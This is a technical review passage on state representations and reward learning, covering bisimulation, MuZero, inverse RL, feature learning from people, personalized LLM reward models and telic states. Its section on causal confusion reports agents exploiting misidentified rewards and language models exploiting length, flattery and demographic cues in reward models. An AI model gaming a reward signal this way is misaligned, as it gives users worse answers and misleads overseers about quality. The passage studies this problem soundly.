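These tasks favoured reward-predictive encodings, since details that didn't matter in one task usually didn't matter in the next. Lehnert and colleagues acknowledge that an encoding that merges each column would be useless for a task arranged in rows. In the coloured grid, a reward-predictive encoding for collecting red objects would also leave out shape, because shape has no effect on any sequence of rewards in that task. Such an encoding can handle changes in how states lead to one another or which states bring rewards, as long as the new goal doesn't depend on a distinction it has dropped.

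### Finding the clusters in images

*Reward-Predictive Clustering* (Lehnert, Frank and Littman, 2022) extended the idea to images. Its algorithm starts with all states in one cluster and splits it wherever the immediate rewards differ. For each state, it then predicts how often the agent will visit each cluster, which amounts to learning successor features with the clusters as base features, and splits any cluster whose states have different predictions. It repeats this step until no cluster needs splitting. In a grid with a reward for entering the right-hand column, the splits spread outwards from the reward until each column has its own cluster.

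The splitting works because bisimilar states have the same successor features if the base features are the same for all states in a cluster. Lehnert and Littman (2018), in *Transfer with Model Features in Reinforcement Learning*, proved this link and bounded the harm that errors can do. If an encoding predicts immediate rewards to within εᵣ and successor features to within ε_ψ, its action values are wrong by at most

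εᵣ/(1 − γ) + ε_ψ(1 + γ)R/(1 − γ)²

where R is the largest reward in the merged model. With γ = 0.9, R = 1 and both errors equal to 0.01, the first term is 0.1 and the second is 1.9. Errors about where the agent is heading can therefore matter much more than errors about immediate rewards.

In the main experiment, the agent received pictures of a combination lock whose three dials showed handwritten digits. The lock opened when the first two dials both showed 9. The third dial was broken and spun at random. The dials had 1,000 combinations, and each could appear in many handwritings, but the algorithm found exactly the 100 clusters that the first two digits define. To do so, it had to discard the less than 0.5% of the data that prediction errors had put into spurious clusters.

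Lehnert and colleagues then froze the encoder and trained only the last layer of a new agent on three altered locks. In the first, one action swapped two digits instead of turning a dial, and in the second, the middle dial turned the other way. Both also had new winning combinations. The agent learned faster than one that started from random weights. An agent that started from the full network trained on the old lock learned more slowly than the one with random weights, because it first had to unlearn its old behaviour.

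The algorithm needs the whole data set at once. It also treats each combination as a separate state, so it doesn't learn that the dials turn independently, which would help it with new combinations. Hlynsson and Wiskott used a simpler method. They trained a network to predict the reward, using the experience of an agent that acted randomly, and took a middle layer as the encoding. In some versions, the reward was discounted by how many steps away it was. The encoding helped two standard algorithms reach a single goal from images, but the training doesn't require the network to predict the rewards for every sequence of actions.

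### Value equivalence and MuZero

A model used for planning can also leave out whatever doesn't affect reward. MuZero, which DeepMind introduced in 2019 as a successor to AlphaZero, learns the consequences of its actions instead of receiving the rules of the game. One network encodes recent observations as a hidden state. A second predicts the reward and the next hidden state from a hidden state and an action. A third estimates the value of a hidden state and the probability that each action is a good choice. The agent plans by searching through imagined sequences of actions.

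Training starts from a real observation, runs the model forward through five of the actions that the agent actually took, and compares its predictions at each step with three targets:

- the reward the agent received;
- the value, estimated from the rewards or game result that followed;
- the action probabilities that the search produced.

The hidden state doesn't have to match the real board or screen in any other way. MuZero, trained separately for each game, played Go, chess and shogi as well as AlphaZero and set a new record across 57 Atari games.

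*The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Grimm, Barreto and colleagues, 2020) gives a theory of such models. A model is value equivalent to the environment, for a set of policies and a set of functions v, if the quantity

E[R + γv(S′)]

is the same in both from every state, for every policy and function in the sets. Here R is the next reward and S′ is the next state. This is the calculation on the right-hand side of the Bellman equation, so a model that gets it right for the relevant policies and values is good enough for planning with them. The larger the sets, the fewer models qualify. If they contain every policy and every function, only a model with the true rewards and transition probabilities does.

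In the coloured grid, suppose every v in the set depends only on the agent's position and which red objects remain. A model that changed the objects' shapes at random on every step would still be value equivalent for collecting red objects. It would no longer be value equivalent if the set also included values for collecting round objects. Under this theory, a designer therefore has to decide which goals and policies the model should serve.

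Even when the goal stays the same, MuZero's model does not reliably evaluate policies unlike those it learned from, as He, Moerland and colleagues found in *What Model Does MuZero Learn?* (2023). This limits how much planning with the model can improve on the current policy.

### From red objects to round ones

Suppose an agent has learned the 76-state description of the coloured grid and its goal then changes to collecting round objects. For simplicity, let each episode end when the agent collects its first object. Each object is round half the time, but the agent cannot tell whether it is, so the best it can do is walk to the nearest object. This takes two steps, and with γ = 0.9 the average return is 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45. An agent that could distinguish the shapes would go to the nearest round object and get an average return of about 0.80.

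Further training cannot help while the encoder stays fixed. The varying rewards may be a sign of a problem, but truly random rewards would look the same.

A trained network doesn't necessarily lose information about shape this completely. A bisimulation loss removes it by pulling the encodings of states that differ only in shape to the same point. Training a network only to predict values neither encourages nor penalizes keeping this information, so some of it may survive, but a designer can't rely on that.

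Zhang and colleagues proved that an ideal bisimulation encoding is sufficient for a new reward if everything that affects this reward also affected the old one. They confirmed this by training an encoder on walking and then using it, unchanged, to learn to stand and run. They add that the same encoder would not work for picking up objects, because a reward for walking does not train it to represent them.

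One of the altered combination locks was a surprising exception. The left dial was now broken, so opening the lock depended on the right dial, which the encoder had learned to ignore. Yet the agent with the frozen encoder had an even larger advantage here than on the other two locks. It learned to set the middle dial to 9 and then keep turning the right one until the lock opened. It didn't need to read the right-hand digit, because it could turn the dial again if the digit was wrong. In the grid, collecting a square object ends the episode, so the agent can't make up for missing information by trying again.

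### Keeping distinctions for later goals

One reply is to choose the encoding for several rewards. Walsh and colleagues' algorithm solves a sample of tasks, finds which features matter in each, and keeps every feature that matters in at least one. If the sample includes a task about colour and another about shape, the agent keeps both features. The guarantees in the hierarchy then carry over to new tasks, provided the sample is large. *State Abstractions for Lifelong Reinforcement Learning* similarly develops state abstractions with guarantees for a distribution of tasks instead of a single one.

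Rare goals are a problem for this approach. If shape matters in 5% of tasks, a random sample of 20 tasks has a 36% chance of including none of them, and it takes 59 tasks to bring that chance below 5%. More varied tasks also leave fewer states to merge. If each of ten yes-or-no details matters for some task, the agent must keep all ten, although any one task may need only two.

Another reply is to give the encoder additional things to predict. Kemertas and Aumentado-Armstrong have it infer the agent's actions, which prevents the encoding from collapsing when there is no reward. *Learning Action-based Representations Using Invariance* (2024) develops this into a bisimulation based on what the agent can control, now or several steps later, instead of on reward. But shape, like a traffic signal, is outside the agent's control, so neither method trains the encoder to preserve it. Predicting the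 whole next image would preserve shape, but also the clouds and buildings that deep bisimulation was designed to ignore.

Vereecken and colleagues propose an intermediate approach. Their agent predicts "outcomes", which are observations that matter for reward but mean the same in every task, and merges states for which it makes the same predictions. If the outcomes include "collected a round object" and "collected a red object", the agent will keep both properties whichever one is currently rewarded. Somebody still has to choose the outcomes, much like choosing base features, but the agent uses the outcomes to decide which states to merge.

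The last reply is to keep the original observations, so that the agent can encode them again when the goal changes. Storing them is practical for many tasks. A million colour images of 84 by 84 pixels take about 21 gigabytes, compared with 0.2 gigabytes for a million encodings of 50 numbers each. Zhang and colleagues' agent already stores images to train its encoder. If it had seen round and square objects while collecting red ones, it could reuse those images once someone told it which would have brought a reward under the new goal. An agent that had kept only the encodings would have to collect new experience.

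Lehnert, Littman and Frank built a version of this into their maze experiment. Alongside its stored encodings, the agent always ran a learner on the unmerged states. It relied on this learner when none of the encodings suited the task, and used the resulting data to construct a new encoding. With this approach, the agent learned no faster than ordinary Q-learning in the first two mazes. Re-encoding is harder with images because Reward-Predictive Clustering cannot update its clusters as data arrive and would have to run again on all the agent's stored data.

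## Learning from people which features their goals depend on

For many tasks, nobody can write down the reward. Drivers, for example, trade off speed, distance from other cars and choice of lane. In *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Abbeel and Ng (2004) doubt that even a competent driver could specify a reward function for driving well. People can still demonstrate a task, correct a robot or choose the better of two results. A learner then has to infer the weights on the features, and sometimes the features themselves, from this behaviour.

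### Matching an expert's features

Inverse reinforcement learning works backwards from behaviour to a reward that would explain it. Abbeel and Ng assume that the expert's reward is w·φ, where the features φ are known and lie between 0 and 1. The weights w are unknown, but their absolute values add up to at most 1. The feature expectations of a policy, written μ(π), are its successor features averaged over starting states, so the policy's value is w·μ(π). If a learner finds a policy whose feature expectations lie within a distance ε of the expert's, then for every allowed w

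|w·μ(π) − w·μ(expert)| ≤ ‖w‖ ‖μ(π) − μ(expert)‖ ≤ ε

The learner therefore doesn't need the true weights. It only needs to collect about as much of each feature as the expert does.

The algorithm keeps a list of policies, starting with an arbitrary one. In each round, it finds the weights under which the expert outperforms every policy on the list by the widest margin, then adds the best policy for those weights to the list. It stops when the margin is at most ε. Some mixture of the listed policies then comes within ε of the expert. The agent follows a mixture by picking one policy at random at the start of each episode.

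With 15 features and γ = 0.9, the theory guarantees, with 95% probability, a loss of at most a tenth of the highest possible value if there are about 19,000 demonstrations. In practice, far fewer were enough. Abbeel and Ng built a driving simulator with 15 features, which recorded the car's lane and the distance to the nearest car in it. One of them drove for two minutes in each of five styles, and the learned policies visibly imitated all five. The weight on collisions was −0.08 when the driver avoided other cars and 0.23 when the driver tried to hit as many as possible. It was only 0.01 when the driver stayed in the middle lane and ignored the other cars, although the car spent about 6% of the time in collisions.

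### What a missing feature does to the weights

The guarantee holds only if the true reward is linear in the given features. If it isn't, Abbeel and Ng bound the extra loss by an amount proportional to the largest error in the reward. The loss can be large when that error is large, as a small example shows.

For example, a driver is on a two-lane road divided into 100 stretches. The right lane has a pothole in 60 of them, and the left lane has none. The driver slightly prefers the right lane, which adds 0.2 to the reward per stretch, but hitting a pothole subtracts 1. The driver keeps right on the 40 clear stretches and moves left for the other 60, which gives a total reward of 8 without discounting.

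Suppose the learner's features record only the lane. The driver's totals are then 40 stretches on the right and 60 on the left. A policy that chooses 40 right-lane stretches at random matches these totals, but on average it hits 24 potholes and gets a reward of −16.

The inferred weights are wrong too. Many methods assume that people are noisily rational, meaning that they choose each option with a probability proportional to the exponential of its reward. Since the driver chose the left lane 60% of the time, the estimated difference in reward between the lanes is ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41 in favour of the left. The driver actually prefers the right lane by 0.2. On a road with all its potholes in the left lane, an agent that maximized the learned reward would still drive in that lane and hit them. More demonstrations on the original road would not help, because the driver would still choose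 the left lane about 60% of the time.

### Building features out of simpler ones

Abbeel and Ng left the automatic construction of features as an open problem. *Feature Construction for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Levine, Popović and Koltun, 2010) describes an algorithm that starts from a large collection of simple features and builds logical conjunctions of the ones relevant to the expert's behaviour. This is the same remedy as adding "red and round" to the coloured grid, except that the designer doesn't have to list every combination.

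They tested it on a simulated highway with two experts. The "lawful" expert avoided high speeds in the right lane, and the "outlaw" avoided them near police cars. Both rules depend on a combination of speed and something else. The table gives the share of mispredictions and the average speed for each method:

| Method | Lawful, mispredicted | Lawful, speed | Outlaw, mispredicted | Outlaw, speed |
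|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | 0% | 2.41 | 0% | 2.38 |
| Feature construction | 22.9% | 2.31 | 24.2% | 2.38 |
| MMPBoost, starting from a speed feature | 24.1% | 2.41 | 24.8% | 2.54 |
| Abbeel and Ng | 38.6% | 1.05 | 39.3% | 1.06 |
| Random | 42.7% | 1.05 | 41.4% | 1.05 |

Abbeel and Ng's algorithm did little better than the random baseline. MMPBoost, which also constructs features but has no proper way to discard irrelevant ones, matched the lawful expert's average speed exactly. But its policy sometimes sped in the right lane, so it had not learned the expert's rule against doing so.

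*Bayesian Nonparametric Feature Construction for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* also builds conjunctions, using a statistical model to decide which ones to include. In both methods somebody has to supply the components, so a conjunction can't record potholes unless one of its components does.

### Teaching one feature at a time

A robot could instead notice that a feature is missing and ask for it. In Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues (2020), in *Feature Expansive Reward Learning*, a robot arm carries a cup of coffee over a laptop, and a person pushes the arm away. If the robot's features include only the height above the table and the angle of the cup, no choice of weights explains the push. To detect this, the robot models the probability of the corrected path τ as proportional to

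exp(β w·Φ(τ))

where Φ(τ) is the sum of the features along the path. The number β measures how consistent the person's behaviour is with the robot's features. When the estimate of β is high, the robot adjusts its weights as usual. When it is low, the robot asks the person to teach it a new feature.

The person teaches the new feature with "feature traces". To teach closeness to the laptop, they place the arm above the laptop and move it away until the distance seems comfortable, then repeat this from other heights and in other directions. The feature should fall steadily along each trace, so every pair of states on it gives a comparison of which state has the higher value. A trace of 39 states, the average length in the experiments, gives 741 comparisons. A neural network learns the feature from these comparisons, with additional training terms that encourage all traces to share one starting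 value and one ending value. The robot then uses the original push to set the new feature's weight.

Bobu and colleagues compared this method with inverse reinforcement learning from full demonstrations, in which a network had to learn the reward from the raw state. In each of three tasks, both methods received two known features and had to learn about a third. Feature traces led to a more accurate reward at every amount of data tested, although each demonstration contained more states than a trace. One reason may be that the network has to learn both what matters and how much it matters from the demonstrations. Good demonstrations also rarely include bad states, such as those directly above the laptop.

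In a user study, 12 people each gave ten traces for each of three features in a simulator. The features they taught had somewhat larger errors than an expert's, but the difference was not statistically significant, and both were far better than an untrained network. Rewards built on the users' features were more accurate than those learned from an expert's demonstrations on the real robot. But all the participants had a technical background, and the researchers told them which features to teach. Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that people may not know how to demonstrate something as abstract as comfort.

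Misleading data also causes problems when learning features. The raw state consisted of the positions of the robot's joints and nearby objects, plus the orientation of its hand. Training on positions and orientations together was difficult because they were correlated, so the main results use one or the other. A later version, *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* (2022), extends the method to teaching a whole reward from scratch, one feature at a time.

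### Asking which behaviours are similar

People can't always break down what they care about into separate features. Bobu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *SIRL*, therefore show a person three robot movements and ask which two are most similar. Someone who cares about the laptop might group two movements that both avoid it, even if they look quite different. The training pulls the encodings of the two similar movements, A and P, together and pushes the third, N, away, by minimizing

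max(d(A, P) − d(A, N) + α, 0)

Here d is the squared distance between two encodings. The loss is zero once N is farther from A than P is, by at least the margin α. A second term is the same with A and P swapped.

Unlike preferences, people's judgments of whether two objects are similar need not depend on the current task. A person who wants red objects today has no reason to prefer round ones, so the learner cannot tell from their preferences whether shape matters. But if they regard a round object and a square one as different, the learner can find out that shape matters before any goal depends on it.

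In simulation, a simulated person judged similarity by four hidden features. The input for a robot arm had 2,037 numbers per movement. With 1,000 queries, the learned features predicted the hidden ones better than any alternative tested, and led to better predictions of new preferences. With only 100 queries, they were no better on the arm than an untrained, random network. Features trained on preferences for particular tasks were often worse than random ones, even with more data. Bobu and colleagues suggest that this training can be worse than no training because it can pick up features that merely correlate with the preferences.

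They then collected 100 similarity judgements from each of ten people, in a simpler version with two features. The encoding learned from these judgements was about twice as predictive of the features as the random network. It also helped predict people's preferences, including those of a person whose judgements the researchers had left out of training. The improvement was much smaller than in simulation, partly because participants found the movements hard to judge on a screen.

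Some also struggled when both features varied at once. The same difficulty arises in the coloured grid, where a person who cares equally about colour and shape has no clear answer when asked to compare a red round object, a red square one and a blue round one.

### Describing features in words

Language can be a quicker way to name a feature. In *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026), researchers at MIT and New York University use a language model to revise a robot's features after a spoken correction. Their system, FLEX, applies three operations in order. If someone says "Don't spill coffee on my laptop!", it can:

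- add the distance to the laptop as a feature, with code to compute it;
- generalize this feature to other electronic devices;
- mask features it judges irrelevant, such as the distance to a bowl.

Demonstrations then determine the weights. Words serve only to identify which features matter, because a demonstration that avoids the laptop could have many explanations.

The researchers measured performance on a scale from 0 for the worst possible path to 1 for the best. In a nine-by-nine grid, an earlier method that could only add features scored 1.00 when a missing feature was the only problem, but 0.59 when an existing feature was too narrow. FLEX consistently achieved higher rewards than the other methods across the experiments, which also included a robot arm and corrections in people's own words.

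Its judgements depend on the language model's assumptions about what people usually mean. These are often reasonable, but someone who worries about coffee on a laptop may not mind it on a pocket calculator. Masking can also hide a feature that matters, because a person may care about the bowl without mentioning it in that correction. *Masked IRL* (2025) similarly uses language to filter out irrelevant parts of the state, but trains a single reward function that takes the instruction as an input.

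### Reward models for language models

Developers of language models face the same problem on a larger scale, since nobody can write a formula for a good answer. They ask people to compare pairs of answers and use the results to train a reward model, which is usually a language model with a new last layer. The earlier layers turn a prompt and an answer into a list of numbers, and the last layer computes the reward as a weighted sum of them. These numbers are the features, and the model learns both them and their weights in training.

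The usual assumption about the comparisons is the Bradley–Terry model:

P(y preferred to y′) = σ(r(x, y) − r(x, y′))

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). If one answer scores 1 point more than the other, for example, the model predicts that people will prefer it 73% of the time.

A single reward function has to average over people who disagree. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (2026) gives the example of one user who prefers formal answers and another who prefers casual ones. A single reward function learns to score the two styles about equally, which suits neither user.

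Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*, deal with this by giving each person h their own weights on shared features:

r_h(x, y) = φ(x, y)·w_h

The reward has the same linear form as in successor features, but its weights vary by person instead of by task. During training, the model learns φ and the raters' weights together from comparisons labelled with who made them. For a new user, it keeps φ fixed and fits only w_h. This is an ordinary logistic regression and needs few examples.

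Barreto and colleagues also studied how to collect the data. Their bound on the model's error goes to zero as the number of raters grows, but not when a fixed group of raters answers more questions, because that group may not represent everyone else. For a given number of comparisons, the bound is smallest when each comparison comes from a newly sampled rater.

Raters also have to weight the features differently from one another. Suppose everyone in the training data gives equal weight to brevity and politeness. The model can then fit the data with a single feature, the sum of the two, which cannot represent the preferences of a new user who wants only brevity. *Personalized Alignment Revisited* (2026) analyses shared features with separate weights for each user and also treats user diversity as the central condition.

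In the main experiments, Barreto and colleagues created artificial raters that each favored or disfavored 13 properties of an answer, such as its length or number of adverbs. They gave the model, a two-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma, the raters' choices but not the list of properties. After ten comparisons from a new rater, a version with 32 learned features correctly predicted that rater's other choices about 70% of the time. Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o, given the same ten examples in their prompts, did no better than chance.

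Barreto and colleagues took a standard reward model, trained without distinguishing between raters, and refitted its last layer for each new user. The refitted models did no better than the original. Features good enough to predict the average opinion apparently didn't contain what the raters disagreed about.

### Do real people differ in this way?

Barreto and colleagues also used existing reward models as stand-ins for groups of real people. Their method matched or beat the alternatives in most cases, and they expected a larger advantage with individuals. Later evidence does not support this so far. Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, analysed two data sets of real people's choices, PRISM and Community Alignment. They split each user's weights into a part shared by everyone and a personal part:

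w_u = w̄ + δ_u

On Community Alignment, the full model predicted about 67% of choices correctly, compared with 64% for the reward model it was built on. Setting every δ_u to zero changed accuracy by less than 0.1 percentage points, so almost all of the improvement came from the shared part. For 60 users not in the training data, learning δ_u from five comparisons reduced accuracy by about 1.2 points. Using more comparisons eliminated this loss but did not produce a gain.

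The method can find personal preferences when they exist. For artificial users with conflicting preferences, a shared direction was right 52% of the time and a user's own direction 91%. Eldagla and colleagues also found that the earlier, more favourable results published for LoRe, a method similar to that of Barreto and colleagues, were unreliable because of a bug in data preparation. On the corrected data, LoRe predicted 99.5% of its training comparisons but only 61% of new ones, fewer than the original reward model did.

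These results seriously challenge the claim that a few comparisons are enough to personalize a reward, but they don't show that people lack stable individual preferences. Eldagla and colleagues used fixed features from a reward model that had not distinguished between raters, the kind of model that Barreto and colleagues could not adapt successfully. The artificial preferences were directions in that feature space, so the method could always express them, but real disagreements may depend on properties that the fixed features don't capture.

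### Features that only accompany what people want

The main objection to learning features from people is that the learner may choose the wrong ones. A feature can predict people's choices because it usually accompanies what they want, and an agent that maximizes the learned reward may then pursue that feature even when doing so doesn't achieve what they want. *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Tien, He and colleagues, 2022) is the first systematic study of this problem.

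They generated 52,326 comparisons from a known reward in each of three simulated robot tasks, trained a neural network to predict them, and used its output as the reward for a new agent:

| Task | Accuracy on new comparisons | Success with learned reward | Success with true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a target | 96.6% | 10% | 83% |
| Feeding a person | 97.6% | 60% | 99% |
| Scratching an itch | 92.8% | 1% | 97% |

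Poor optimization did not cause the failures. Under the learned reward, the unsuccessful agent in the feeding task scored 277, while a successful agent trained on the true reward scored 124.

The feeding failure arose because the training examples barely distinguished between the spoon's position and its distance from the mouth. Let y be the spoon's position, with the mouth at 0 and positive numbers in front of the face. The distance to the mouth is |y|, so a reward of −|y| is highest at the mouth. In nearly all the training examples, the spoon approached from the front, where |y| and y are equal, so a reward of −y predicted the comparisons almost as well. But −y keeps rising as the spoon moves past the mouth and behind the head. At y = −10, for example, −y gives a reward of 10, while −|y| gives −10.

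New comparisons from the same source can't reveal this mistake, because they come from the front too. The agent runs into it when it reaches states that the training data didn't cover. In the reaching task, the data contained a slight correlation between high speed and high reward, and the arm learned to fold up and spin. Tien and colleagues tried penalizing agents for departing from the training data, but this made the results even worse, because the agent exploited the penalty too.

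They also tested what happens when a relevant feature is missing. When the reward network couldn't observe the food on the spoon, success in the feeding task fell from 97% to 4%. The robot brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food on the way. An agent trained on the true reward succeeded 99% of the time, even though it couldn't observe the food either. In this case, the feature was necessary for learning the goal but not for carrying it out.

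Agents can make this kind of mistake even when the reward is correct. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) discusses CoinRun, a video game in which the coin is always on the right during training. Agents can learn to run to the right instead of getting the coin, because the policy itself can rely on the misleading feature.

Reward models for language have similar weaknesses. *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition* (2026) lists answer length, flattery, particular concepts and demographic cues among the features that language models can exploit. For instance, if raters often prefer longer answers because those answers contain more information, a language model may learn to write longer answers that contain no more information.

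### Separating what matters from what accompanies it

Removing irrelevant features from the input can help. In the reaching task, performance improved almost steadily as Tien and colleagues removed them. This didn't help with feeding, where the network had misused the position of the spoon, which is a relevant feature. Adding a feature can also help. The scratching robot failed even when its network could observe everything relevant and had perfectly accurate comparisons, but it did much better once the input included a feature for "scratched". However, identifying in advance which features to remove or add is much of the problem.

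Researchers can also collect comparisons that separate the candidate features. A single comparison between a spoon 5 centimetres in front of the mouth and a spoon 5 centimetres behind it would contradict a reward of −y, while thousands of ordinary comparisons would not. *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) develops a method of this kind, which detects features whose importance is unclear from earlier data and targets questions at them. The method assumes a list of candidate features, which may come from a designer, a learned model or a language model, and it will not generate questions about features missing from that list.

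People can also give reasons for their preferences. In *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), people choose between two clips of robot navigation and tag the reason for their choice. A network has to predict both the choice and the reason. The reasons provide extra information because two features that always predict the same choice may still correspond to different reasons.

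Several methods for language models try to make the reward depend less on known misleading features. RRM adds training examples designed to counteract these features. CROME varies the properties that should matter and trains on the altered answers. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) divides the model's features into those that should affect the reward and those that shouldn't. On mathematical problems, its average reward hardly changed with the length of the answer. The standard deviation across groups of answers of different lengths was 0.03.

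Treating length as irrelevant makes sense in mathematics, where extra length does not make a solution more correct. In ordinary conversation, though, some people want short answers and others want detail. Barreto and colleagues' artificial raters had preferences about length, among other properties, and a reward model trained to ignore length could not have learned that part of their preferences.

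## Telic states: deriving the state representation from the goal

Someone who only wants to reach the park can treat every route there as the same, but if they also want a coffee on the way, they have to distinguish the routes that pass a café from those that don't. Amir and colleagues use this example to introduce telic states, named after the Greek *telos*, meaning an end or purpose. The methods described so far learn features from dynamics, rewards or people, whereas this approach starts with the goal and uses it to determine which differences matter.

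The idea draws on Dharmakīrti, a Buddhist philosopher of about the seventh century, who held that only particulars are real, such as the cup someone sees on the table, while general categories are mental constructs. People call different objects "cups" because each can help quench thirst. Amir, Niv and Langdon (2023), in *States as goal-directed concepts*, give the similar example of "fire", a concept that groups things by whether they can warm someone who is cold. They propose that an agent's states are concepts of this kind.

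### From preferences to states

An experience is a sequence of observations and actions, h = o₁, a₁, …, oₙ, aₙ. Chance usually plays a part, so a policy π produces a probability distribution over experiences, written Pπ. Like Bowling and colleagues, Amir and colleagues define a goal g as a preference relation over such distributions. A ⪰ B means that A is at least as good as B for this goal. If B ⪰ A holds too, then A and B are equally good, written A ~ B. A telic state is a class of equally good distributions, and the telic state representation is the set of all these classes:

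S_g = Δ(H)/~

Here Δ(H) is the set of all distributions over experiences, and the slash means "divided into classes by".

Amir and colleagues simplify the park example by grouping single routes. Six routes form one telic state if the goal is just to reach the park, and two if it includes coffee. The full version instead groups people's habits by how often they lead past the café. Two people who each pass it on 80% of walks share a telic state, even if they never use the same street, while someone who passes it on 20% of walks is in a different one.

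If a goal has a utility function, its telic states are the level sets of that function, each containing all distributions with the same expected utility. For example, when the goal in the coloured grid is to collect red objects, all policies with an expected return of 1.56 belong to one telic state. Multiplying every reward by ten changes the returns but not the telic states. Abel and Ho similarly argue that a reward such as 7 has no meaning until one knows which preferences it helps to express.

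Goals without a utility function can also have telic states. The definition requires preferences to be transitive and every distribution to be as good as itself, but not the other axioms behind Markov rewards. The taxi company that wants fast trips within an energy limit can sort distributions by their average time and energy use. Someone who finds justice and mercy incomparable cannot rank some telic states against each other. The framework therefore covers more goals than rewards do, although this generality comes from Bowling and colleagues' definition of a goal.

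Ordinary rewards can express one goal that was meant to go beyond them. In an extended version of *States as goal-directed concepts*, Amir, Niv and Langdon (2024) consider an agent that values certain observations only when they follow certain actions. They connect this with "flow", the absorption people describe in sport or art. The agent's goal is a weighted count of neighbouring pairs of observations and actions. An ordinary reward can assign the same weights because it can depend on the latest observation, the action and the observation that follows.

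### Ignoring small differences

Under the strict definition, passing the café on 80% of walks and on 80.1% are different telic states. Amir and colleagues therefore add a sensitivity, ε. If the goal is to have experiences of a certain kind, such as paths that reach the exit of a maze, two distributions A and B are equivalent when

|A(exit) − B(exit)| ≤ ε

where A(exit) is the probability of reaching the exit under A.

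This rule does not produce classes, because it isn't transitive. With ε = 0.1, probabilities of 0.10 and 0.18 are equivalent, and so are 0.18 and 0.26, but 0.10 and 0.26 are not. Fixed cut-offs would solve the problem, but they would separate some distributions that are almost identical. Amir and colleagues use cut-offs in their main example, so the flaw is specific to this formula.

People's preferences may not be transitive either. Some experiments have found people who choose A over B, B over C, and C over A. Amir and colleagues reply that people judge options from random samples of experience, so their choices can be inconsistent even when their preferences are not. This could explain some of the findings. But if a person's preferences were intransitive, no ranking of telic states from worst to best would fit them.

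### Telic distance

To improve its policy, an agent needs to know how far it is from a telic state it wants to reach. Amir and colleagues define the telic distance from a policy π to a telic state S as

R = min D(P‖Pπ), over all P in S

where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

D(P‖Q) = Σ P(h) log₂(P(h)/Q(h))

The sum is over all experiences h, and this logarithm gives the result in bits. The distribution P\* that achieves the minimum is the information projection of Pπ onto S.

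For example, suppose a walker passes the café on 20% of walks and would like to do so on 80%. The nearest distribution in the desired telic state keeps the walker's relative preferences among café routes, and among the other routes, and changes only the totals. The telic distance is

0.8 log₂(0.8/0.2) + 0.2 log₂(0.2/0.8) = 1.6 − 0.4 = 1.2 bits

The definition comes from Sanov's theorem, which describes how likely a random sample is to look as if it came from a different distribution. If the walker keeps the old habits for N walks, the probability of passing the café on at least 80% of them shrinks roughly as 2^(−1.2N). For ten walks, this gives 1 in 4,096. The exact probability is about 1 in 13,000, and the estimate differs because the theorem gives only the rate of exponential decline.

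To reduce the distance, the agent adjusts the parameters θ of its policy a little at a time:

θ ← θ − η∇D(P\*‖Pπ)

The gradient ∇ gives the direction in which the divergence rises fastest, and η sets the size of the step. If θ is the walker's probability of taking a café route, the slope at θ = 0.2 is −0.8/0.2 + 0.2/0.8 = −3.75 (using natural logarithms). With η = 0.02, the first update raises θ from 0.2 to 0.275.

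Amir and colleagues apply the method to an agent that chooses between two levers. Suppose the left lever wins 80% of the time and the right one 40%, and the agent wants to average seven wins in ten pulls. If it starts by choosing each lever half the time, it averages six. In the nearest distribution that averages seven wins, it chooses the left lever 54% of the time. As the agent moves towards this distribution and recalculates the nearest one, it settles on choosing the left lever 75% of the time, which averages exactly seven wins.

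Amir and colleagues compare this with probability matching, people's tendency to spread their choices instead of always picking the best option. But the resemblance depends on the goal. If the goal is eight wins, the agent ends up choosing the left lever every time.

One limitation of telic distance is that it can be finite even when no policy can reach the telic state. In the example, the left lever pays off 86% of the time in the nearest distribution with seven wins, but its actual rate is 80% and the agent cannot change that rate. If the goal is ten wins in ten pulls, the distance never falls below 3.2 bits, although reducing it still leads the agent to the better lever.

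### Telic-controllability

In *Learning telic-controllable state representations*, Amir and colleagues ask whether an agent can reach all of its telic states. They measure the size of a policy change by the divergence of the new distribution over experiences from the old one, and limit each change to the agent's capacity, δ. A representation is telic-controllable if the agent can reach every telic state from its default policy in a finite number of such changes. They consider this desirable because the agent can then adapt when its goal shifts.

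If the agent can't reach some telic state S, their algorithm creates an intermediate one:

1. Search for all the telic states that the agent can reach from its default policy.
2. For each unreachable state S, find P\*, the distribution in S nearest to the default.
3. Mix P\* with the default distribution, giving P\* as much weight as the capacity allows. Call the result P_M.
4. Make a new telic state S_M from all distributions that are equivalent to P_M within ε, and rank it between the default state and S.
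5. Repeat until the agent can reach every state.

Suppose the walker's goal is to get coffee on at least 80% of walks. There are then two telic states, one for habits that meet the goal and one for habits that don't. Going from 20% to 80% requires a change of 1.2 bits, which exceeds the walker's capacity of 0.5 bits per change. The largest change within that capacity gives a mixture that passes the café on 58% of walks. From there, reaching 80% requires only 0.16 bits.

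This changes the goal, since the walker now prefers 58% to 20% for its own sake. The new goal can rank habits oddly. With ε = 0.05, the new intermediate telic state covers habits between 53% and 63%. A walker who gets coffee on 70% of walks is still in the lowest state, so the new goal ranks a 70% habit below a 58% one. Extending the intermediate state up to 80% would prevent this.

The algorithm also doesn't match the definition. The definition doesn't require each change of policy to lead to a new telic state. The walker could go from 20% to 40%, then to 60% and 80%, and each change would require less than 0.16 bits. If an agent can vary its policy smoothly, it can always divide a large change into ones that fit within its capacity, however small that is. The walker's original representation was therefore already telic-controllable by the definition.

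The algorithm is stricter, because it continues from a new policy only if that policy belongs to a telic state the agent hasn't reached before. The policy update described above already reflects progress within a telic state, since the telic distance keeps falling as the walker goes from 20% to 80%. The restriction might make sense for an agent that can't detect this progress, so splitting states is useful only under an additional assumption that the definition leaves out.

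### The corridor example

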